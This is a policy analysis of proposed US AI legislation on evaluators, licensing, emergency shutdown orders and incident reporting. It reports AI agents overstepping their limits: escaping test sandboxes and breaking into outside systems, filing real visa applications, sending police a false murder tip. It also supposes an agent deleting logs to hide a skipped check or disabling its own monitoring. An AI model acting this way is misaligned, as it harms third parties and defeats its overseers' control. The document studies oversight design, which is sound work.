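| OpenAI blueprint (June 2026) | Compulsory testing by CAISI | The tester has no power to block release | No |
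| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Private evaluators with a government licence | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | Partly: head of the office and treatment of state laws |
| Anthropic draft (October 2026) | Evaluators without licences | A court, if the government persuades it | No |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Government evaluators inside companies | Enforcement of binding safety standards | Yes, new bill |
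| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Government review before release | Refusal of approval | Yes, new bill |

### Private evaluators

The July FRONTIER Act requires two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit of whether a large developer followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. If it had promised to run one test before each release, it would only need to show that it had done so.

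Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and have its methods approved. It could then see unredacted records, examine systems and question staff.

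The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less opportunity to negotiate the wording. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it would do about any recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would have to pass the opinion to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. If the IVO later learned something that made its earlier approval wrong, it would have seven days to report it.

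The developer chooses its evaluator and would presumably pay it, which is an obvious weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks that put together mortgage securities, and gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. The bill addresses part of this problem well by requiring the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

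Other parts of the bill weaken that incentive. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO's main risk would therefore be losing its licence, and the under secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work.

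A developer could also reject the IVO's advice. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not responding to its report, but no specific fine for responding that the developer will do nothing. The under secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, which might stop developers from refusing to act. Otherwise, the government would have to wait until the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

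A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, published by Politico in October, would let evaluators operate without a government licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reaction from safety advocates. Existing evaluators could start work without waiting for an agency to write licensing rules. But the government could not revoke an evaluator's licence, and so would lose its best means of disciplining one that was too lenient with a client.

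### Government evaluators and binding standards

The SAFE AI Act, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and two colleagues outlined in November, relies more on the government's own staff. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have the regulator enforce binding safety standards.

A government inspector does not lose a client by being strict, and can see what happens between reports. In the visa case, an inspector reading the test logs might have found the May applications in time to prevent the ones in August. Inspection is also the most direct way to oversee models that a company uses internally and never releases.

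Inspectors stationed inside a company may still fail to act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, keeps examiners inside the largest ones. Its 2017 review of the Wells Fargo scandal, in which employees opened accounts that customers never asked for, found that the office knew in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives and failed to follow them up properly. AI inspectors would need a duty to pass on serious concerns, and their managers would need a deadline for responding. Good inspectors would also be hard to hire because the industry pays more.

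Binding standards could let the government, rather than developers, decide what counts as safe. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for a developer's framework, but the developer would still write it and would have to identify the level of ability at which a model could become catastrophically dangerous. Under a binding standard, the government could set that level itself, for instance by defining how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

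In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups asked Senate leaders to give the government this power. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and that voluntary commitments went only as far as the companies allowed. OpenAI's reported silence about the German website supports the first point.

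An effective standard is hard to write. Researchers can show that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but failing to is much weaker evidence that it can't. If regulators put a particular test into a binding rule, companies will train and prepare for that test, and the rule may stay in force after better tests exist. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the required outcome in law and letting the agency update the tests. But the more freedom the agency has to change the tests, the less certain companies will be about what they must do.

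### Approval before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. This is the clearest change from the July FRONTIER Act, which would let a company release a model without approval unless the government found a reason to stop it.

The best argument for a licence is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will get them back. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the evidence. That burden mattered in 1960, when the makers of the drug thalidomide applied to sell it in the United States. A drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, but Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, kept rejecting the evidence as inadequate. While she waited for better data, doctors elsewhere discovered that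 the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but it was not approved for sale in the United States during that period.

Kelsey could ask for studies of a particular drug in particular patients. AI regulators have no equally reliable test for a general-purpose model, and this is the strongest argument against licensing. Approval would therefore depend heavily on the judgement of officials, who would control when a company could start earning money from a product that might have cost billions to develop. After *Slaughter*, those officials would also answer to a president who could fire them. An administration could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's, citing safety each time, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the real reason.

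Both arguments are strong, but they don't apply equally to every model. A regulator can still act after release if a model runs only on the company's servers, because the company can withdraw it, but published weights can't be recalled. Requiring a licence only to release the weights of the most capable models would therefore provide much of the benefit while giving officials less power over ordinary products. It would not address models that escape their limits during testing, before the company has asked to release them.

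OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint has some features of a licensing system but no power to refuse a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. With $10 million a year, CAISI would probably miss deadlines, and each missed deadline would favour the developer. Kelsey also worked under a deadline, but she could stop it from expiring by rejecting the application. The blueprint is also much weaker than the licensing agency Altman proposed to senators in 2023.

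Other proposals leave licensing open or adopt only part of it. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put off the choice by requiring a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI. The plan could recommend licensing.

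### Emergency orders

Some legislators want the government to be able to shut down a model that is already running. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The July FRONTIER Act sets out in detail how such a power would work.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Anthropic's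 20 incomplete visa applications would fall far short of this threshold by themselves, so the secretary would have to show that the same behaviour could foreseeably lead to much greater harm.

The word "imminent" may limit the power less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a secretary could argue that any model with a current, material chance of causing a catastrophe qualifies. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The sponsors could resolve this by requiring that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

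An order would at first be provisional, based on a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing one, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. Suppose the secretary serves an order on BigLab on 1 March. BigLab has 10 days, until 11 March, to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days, until 10 April, to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show BigLab the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.

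The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the facts behind it. If both sides use all their time, the secretary has five days left to do this. A secretary who misses the deadline cannot issue another provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

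BigLab could not challenge the provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. It could therefore lose the use of its model for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence, and competitors might release a better model in that time. If BigLab sued over the final order, the federal district court in Washington, DC, would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would consider whether the secretary's decision was reasonable and lawful, which is an easier test for the government than proving its case from the beginning.

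The secretary could restrict particular users or uses instead of shutting down the whole model. For example, an order might block a model's hacking abilities for the general public while allowing approved security researchers to keep using them. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, so someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently could keep using the model.

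Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. That is more than twice the average daily revenue of a company that had just entered the very large tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, but less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's, which is more than $1 billion a day. The criminal penalties would probably matter more to Alphabet's executives. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

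The bill would also restrict the government. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration used export controls for this purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic's models in June, the developer could ask the court to declare the action unenforceable. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

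Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act here more than some of the criticism suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* points out that the draft sets a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that only the Commerce Department would effectively be able to stop a model. The July FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same threshold and also gives the power to Commerce. The important difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

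Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under current law. Anthropic called the wording that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Requiring the government to go to a judge first is defensible, because it would protect companies from a president who wanted to punish them, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the government would need convincing evidence when it knew least about the model. A short provisional order that expired within days unless a judge approved it would let the government act quickly without letting the secretary alone shut a company down for 45 days.

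## Which events would have to be reported

The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order only after learning that something was wrong, and under the July FRONTIER Act most of that information would come from the developers. Every frontier developer, even one too small to need an audit, would have to report any "critical safety incident" involving its own models, a term the bill defines as covering four kinds of event.

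### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The clearest requirement is that developers report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any unauthorised change or copying. The House of Representatives text sets no minimum level of damage, so this would apply if a hacker opened the files and took nothing, and apparently also if an employee opened them without authorisation. This requirement would not cover a failed attempt to gain access, even a month-long one by a foreign intelligence service, although the government would very much want to know about it.

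The trigger for actual harm is much narrower. It covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so it has the same threshold as an emergency order, which is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to attack hospital computers and caused $900 million in damage and no more than 50 casualties, this trigger would not require a report. An event above the threshold would usually be in the news before the developer reported it, so the public would rarely learn of the event from the report, though the report might explain it.

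Whether an event must be reported would also depend on the kind of harm. If a model used in hospitals miscalculated a drug dose and 60 patients died, the developer would probably not have to report it, because a calculation error involves no weapon, cyberattack, serious crime or escape from control.

"Loss of control" is the trigger most relevant to AI agents, but the bill does not define it. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, repeats the phrase without explaining it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests it, and asks the sponsors to put that reading into the bill. A developer could reasonably argue that it never lost control of such a model because its staff could have switched the model off at any time. The bill's wording gives this argument some support, because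 its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control", and courts usually assume that Congress means different things by different phrases.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, may have seen the problem. In August he pushed to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A definition of containment would be a natural place to specify whether an hour-long escape must be reported.

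The deception trigger has so many conditions that a developer could often avoid reporting. The model must have deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a coding agent deleted part of a log to hide that it had skipped a security check, the developer would have to decide whether this made an event with more than 50 casualties materially more likely. Most companies would probably conclude that it did not. The trigger also excludes deception of outside evaluators, even though the bill relies on them to judge the largest developers.

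Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count either. This exception is sensible because developers test whether their models will cheat by tempting them to, and having to report each time a model cheated would discourage that testing.

Trahan's revised version reportedly adds near misses, incidents affecting critical infrastructure and incidents that the developer should have known about. The infrastructure category could cover many of the incidents that fall below the $1 billion threshold. If a hacker used a model to shut down a town's water plant for a day and nobody was hurt, the July text probably wouldn't require a report, but the revised version might.

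The "should have known" rule could change developers' behaviour more, because a company that could face penalties for incidents it should have noticed would have a reason to look for them sooner. Under the July text, the duty begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That covers a company whose engineers have read alarming logs and avoided drawing the obvious conclusion, but not a company where nobody has read the logs. Incidents can go undetected for weeks. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer notes that the company detected it only in late September.

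Developers can fairly reply that their agents produce far more text than any staff could read, and that an incident always looks obvious afterwards. The legal test could therefore be whether the company's monitoring was reasonable at the time.

### The longer list in Moran's bill

Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the "kill switch" bill, also wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its June text lists seven categories of reportable events, including attempts by a model to escape human control, threats to model weights, and near misses. Three others cover the dangerous abilities of helping with cyberattacks, helping with weapons, and speeding up AI research. The commerce secretary could add categories by rule, whereas the July FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary no express power to do so.

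Moran's bill has no fixed computing threshold. It would give the secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, based on their capabilities or other measures. The bill could therefore cover a company like LeanLab, the invented developer in the previous section whose efficient training method keeps it outside the FRONTIER Act.

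The control category is broader than anything in the FRONTIER Act. It covers any attempt by a model to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access to systems. An attempt is enough, so developers would have to report it even if they could have switched the model off.

The exception for tests is narrower here. The developer must show that the test alone produced the behaviour, that the model was not in production use, and that the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in real use. The last condition is hard to meet, because developers usually run tests to find out how a model will act in real use. A cautious company would report most such behaviour, but a less cautious one could decide that its test was too artificial to indicate anything.

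The ability categories require a report even when nothing has happened. One clear benefit is that the government could learn about a dangerous model while it was still inside the company. But the drafting is circular, because in choosing which models to cover, the secretary must give particular weight to whether they can do the things the bill makes reportable. A model's hacking ability could therefore bring it under the law, and its developer would then have to report that ability.

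The category on AI research, by contrast, is too narrow. It applies when a model has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI. But developers normally ask models to do this work. Read literally, the bill would not require a report about a model that did a year's research in a week on its developer's instructions. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this.

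Moran's bill also has no general category for deaths or injuries. It would not cover the hospital that gave 60 patients the wrong dose unless the secretary wrote a rule to include such cases. The July FRONTIER Act does not cover that case either.

### The October guidance

The three agencies' voluntary guidance starts from a different question: did the agent do something that nobody told it to do? In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term, and the document applies it to systems that most of the bills would call frontier AI.)

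Those limits may be "explicit or implicit". Including implicit limits matters because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. For example, an operator who asks an agent to fill in a practice form will not think to tell it to leave the real one alone. But when a limit is implicit, people can argue afterwards about what the operator meant.

Hoefer explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or the information on it is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can therefore be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without anyone asking it to.

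The definition leaves out much of what people mean by an AI incident. If a criminal tells a model to write malicious software and it complies, the model has followed its instructions, so there is no control incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people that took a wider view, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The October guidance is narrower because it is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

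According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Moran's definition is much stricter. It requires that the incident was reasonably likely, posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards.

Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and reaches the login page of a water company's control system. If it fails to get in only because the company changed its password that morning, Moran's near-miss category would probably apply, since luck prevented the harm. That category would not apply if the developer's own firewall stopped the agent at the last moment, although the escape attempt might still be reportable under the category on control. The guidance could treat both events as near misses.

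Moran's approach reduces the number of reports by leaving out cases where the safeguards worked, but it would also hide how often they were needed. A developer whose last firewall stops an agent every day, rather than once a year, needs attention before that firewall fails.

The table compares the three texts.

| Event | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Incident Reporting Act | October guidance (voluntary) |
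|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Also attempted theft with a credible chance of success | Only if an agent did it without instructions |
| Escape from control | "Loss of control", undefined | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access | Significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits |
| Deception | Only of the developer, and only if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Attempts to deceive evaluators or operators | If it compromises the operator's limits or oversight |
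| Dangerous ability, with no event | Not covered | Cyberattacks, weapons and AI research | Not covered |
| Death, injury or damage | Only above the catastrophic threshold | No separate category | Not required |
| Near miss | Not covered | Only if luck prevented serious harm | Any reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident |

The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also let the government learn about some of these events by having its own staff examine models directly.

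### Three incidents from 2026

Three incidents show how much these differences matter. Assume that each law had been in force and covered the models involved.

The 20 visa applications fit the guidance best. The model used the real form instead of the practice one, so the action was uninstructed and went beyond the task. The only doubt is whether the action was significant, since the State Department processed none of the applications.

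The bills fit less well. The incident that led the White House task force to demand immediate disclosure might not have required a report under either of them. Nobody stole any weights or suffered catastrophic harm, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, so a report under the July FRONTIER Act would depend on whether leaving the practice site counted as a loss of control. Moran's bill would require a report only if the model had attempted something like evading oversight or getting unauthorised access. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task, on a form that any member of the public can open. A lawyer might argue that Anthropic had not authorised it to use the public site, but the bill does not specify whose permission counts.

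Claude models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, which was a more serious group of incidents. The owners of those systems suffered a cybersecurity incident in every case, but it is harder to decide whether these were also control incidents, because the company wanted the models to hack something. If a model attacked exactly the target it was given, and that target turned out to be a real system, the guidance might not count a control incident because the action looks instructed, whereas going looking for other targets does not.

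Under the July FRONTIER Act, whether Anthropic had to report would depend on how its models reached the outside systems. If the test environment had an open internet connection, Anthropic could argue that the models had not escaped. Moran's bill would probably have required a report, because the models accessed the systems without their owners' authorisation. Anthropic might have claimed the exception for tests, but it would have had to show that breaking into real systems indicated nothing about how the models would act in real use.

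The third was a cyber incident involving two of OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI disclosed it in July and called it "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Erin Houchin complained that week that an escaped model had reached systems "it was never supposed to touch", according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

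This incident is the easiest of the three to classify. The models escaped and broke into another company's systems, so both bills would probably have required OpenAI to report it, and the guidance would treat it as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI's best defence under the July FRONTIER Act would be that it could have stopped the models, but that would sound weak after they had reached another company's systems.

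Neither bill would have required Hugging Face to report the intrusion, because both apply only to developers of the most advanced models. Yet *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that Hugging Face published its account first and OpenAI followed five days later. A victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does, and has less reason to conceal whose model was responsible. The July FRONTIER Act would at least let a victim report through its confidential channel for members of the public.

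| Incident | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Revised FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | Unclear | Possibly, as a near miss | Probably not | Control incident, if significant |
| Intrusions during Claude cybersecurity tests | Unclear | Possibly, as a near miss | Probably | Cybersecurity incident; control incident if uninstructed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably | Probably | Probably | Both kinds of incident |

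### How broad the duty should be

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned against the simplest response to these gaps, which would be to require reports of everything unusual. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), an article about earlier proposals for a national incident database, he argued that sweeping requirements would burden companies and could produce little useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

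Banking provides some evidence for his view. American banks can face heavy penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but usually none for reporting an innocent one. Banks, casinos and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4 per cent of the reports in its sample. Investigators also search old reports when they open new cases, so some of the others were still useful. The AI bills have a similar imbalance, with fines for failing to report but none for reporting too much.

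There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but each runs many agents. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tests a month, and an agent steps outside its task in one of every 10,000. That makes 100 events a month. If every event had to be reported, five such companies would send the government 6,000 reports a year. If only one event in 50 affected an outside system, a law limited to those events would produce 120 reports a year. A small office could investigate 120 reports properly, but not 6,000.

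Vague terms make the problem worse, because the laws and guidance depend on words such as "significant", "materially" and "loss of control", which developers have no agreed way to measure. Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. The agent acted beyond its task without instruction, which would be a control incident if the definition didn't include the word "significant". Two honest companies could interpret "significant" differently, and the one with the stricter standard would appear to have the more dangerous models.

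Moran's bill deals with unclear definitions better than the July FRONTIER Act. It requires the secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly and to minimise unnecessary ambiguity. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary set the format of reports but doesn't expressly authorise a definition of "loss of control". That omission matters more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to decide what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency. If Congress wants the agency to define the term, it should say so in the bill.

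Even with clear categories, incident statistics would be misleading without a measure of how much companies use their models. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, compares AI with aviation, where the government knows how safe flying is per mile. The number of incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rose by almost 50 per cent between April and October 2025. The rise could be due to more dangerous AI, more users or more journalists covering it. Neither bill lists the number of hours that agents had run as something a report must include, but both let the government ask for extra information, so it could require that figure.

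Thierer's narrower approach also has a serious drawback, because warnings often come from events that harm nobody. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A rule covering only crashes would not have required United to report the near miss.

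Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed a compromise in the Bloomberg Government article. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. This would keep the number of mandatory reports low. But none of the three incidents from 2026 seems to have caused a death, disrupted critical infrastructure or involved those materials, so companies could probably have withheld all of them. OpenAI's reported silence about the German website suggests that some companies would withhold such incidents.

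A better reporting rule would depend on facts that a company can check. Congress could require a report whenever an agent in training or testing enters, changes or sends information to an outside system that the agent's operator did not intend it to use. All three incidents would qualify, and network records would usually show whether such an event had happened. Nobody would have to decide whether 20 incomplete visa applications were significant, or whether a company had lost control of a model it could still switch off.

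This rule would miss an agent that disabled its own monitoring without leaving the developer's computers, so the bills would still need their triggers for control and deception. It would also be too broad for products already in use, because agents that shop and send messages constantly deal with outside systems, and some will make minor mistakes such as buying groceries the user didn't want. For those products, the law would need a minimum level of harm, preferably well below 50 casualties.

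Not every near miss that stays inside the company needs its own report. The July FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Congress could add to that summary a count of near misses, the safeguard that stopped each one, and the number of hours agents had run. The government could then ask for details if the same firewall kept stopping them. But as the bill stands, a company like QuietLab, which spends $4 billion on AI but has almost no revenue, would not have to send the summary at all.

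## How a report would be filed, checked and investigated

A company first has to notice an incident and decide whether the law covers it. Once the company files a report, the agency has to read it, warn anyone in danger and find out what went wrong. The table lists these steps in order.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs, alerts, complaints | A suspected incident | Nobody reads the logs |
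| Decision | The facts and the legal definition | A choice to report or not | The company reads the definition too narrowly |
| First notice | Whatever the company knows so far | An initial report | Lawyers hold it back until the facts are complete |
| Updates | New findings | A corrected report | The first version stands although it is wrong |
| Triage | All incoming reports | An order of urgency | A serious report waits behind trivial ones |
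| Notice to others | The agency's first reading | Warnings to Congress, other agencies and people affected | The victim never hears |
| Root-cause analysis | Logs, interviews, the model itself | An explanation | The company has deleted the logs or changed the model |
| Corrective action | The explanation | New limits or better monitoring | The fix prevents only an exact repeat |
| Closure | Evidence that the fix works | Written findings | The agency takes the company's word for it |

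The bills set rules for the early steps and leave most of the later ones to the agency.

### Noticing an incident and deciding to report it

Sometimes the victim is the first to notice an intrusion. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models in July. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that Claude models had broken into three other organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

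Anthropic's review also missed a break-in. The company used an AI agent to find the test records in which Claude might have had internet access, and scanned roughly 141,000 of them. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the agent had overlooked some. Staff came across the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Without an outside evaluator, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

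Once staff suspect an incident, somebody has to decide whether it meets the legal definition. Neither the July FRONTIER Act's reporting section nor Moran's bill requires a company to record a decision not to report. A short written reason, naming the person who decided, would let an inspector check later whether the company was reading the definition too narrowly. This practice would fit in the FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks, where large developers would have to describe how they identify critical safety incidents. An auditor would check every year that they did what they had described.

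### When each clock starts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have given a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after it "discovers" one. Moran's bill allows seven days from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. The July FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has.

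Suppose an engineer reads an alarming log on a Monday and the company's lawyers conclude on Friday that it records a reportable incident. Under the Great American AI Act, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period would start on Monday if the log was clear enough to convince a reasonable person. Under Moran's wording, the start seems to depend on what people at the company believed, so an honest misreading might delay it.

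It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If an automated monitor flags a log on Friday night and nobody opens the alert until Tuesday, the company could argue that it didn't know until Tuesday. Under federal medical-privacy rules, a hospital is treated as having discovered a breach of patient records as soon as any employee knows about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Congress could borrow that wording, which would also supply the "should have known" rule that Trahan's revised bill reportedly contains.

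Anthropic's handling of the July break-ins suggests that the short 72-hour deadline is feasible. The company identified the three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations and its testing partner the following Monday. Its account was incomplete because it had not yet found the January break-in. A longer deadline would produce fuller first reports, but the same model might repeat the behaviour while the company was writing one. Requiring a short first notice and then updates avoids this trade-off.

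Moran's bill requires updates whenever there is important new information. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report "as necessary" but doesn't clearly require it to. Moran's bill directs the commerce secretary to require faster reports in emergencies but doesn't specify a number of hours. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act both give developers 24 hours to tell the police about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

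### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia Police Department website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the site contained no description of the killer.

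The tip went to spam, and no homicide detective received it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its own report two days later. Anthropic also notified the White House. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

None of the three bills would clearly have required a report. The Great American AI Act comes closest, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Anthropic could reply that no measure had failed, since its instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms. The FRONTIER Act depends on the undefined phrase "loss of control" and covers only incidents involving a frontier model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may have taken fewer than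 10^26 operations to train.

The table assumes that the tip qualified and that Anthropic filed its report on 7 October, the day it told the police. The last row adds a "should have known" rule to the 72-hour deadline and assumes that reasonable monitoring would have caught the tip within a week.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Position on 7 October | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (15 days) | 28 September | 13 October | Six days early | None |
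| AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | 28 September | 5 October | Two days late | $4 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (72 hours) | 28 September | 1 October | Six days late | $6 million |
| 72 hours with "should have known" | 25 July | 28 July | 71 days late | $71 million |

The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. The choice of a three-, seven- or 15-day deadline would have affected only the end of that period, but a "should have known" rule could have affected all of it by giving the company a reason to read its logs sooner.

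It could also discourage companies from reporting incidents they discover late. On 28 September, Anthropic would have discovered that its report was already 62 days late. It would have faced a fine of up to $62 million if it reported the incident, and no fine if it kept quiet and nobody found out. Congress could avoid this by capping the fine for a company that reports within 72 hours of finding an incident, and making inadequate monitoring a separate offence with its own penalty.

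### What a report should contain

In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed that every report cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. Using the same categories in every report would let an agency compare incidents across companies.

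The bills call for less information. The table lists specific questions based on the Georgetown categories, along with others an investigator would need answered, and gives the answers for the police tip.

| Information | The police tip | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
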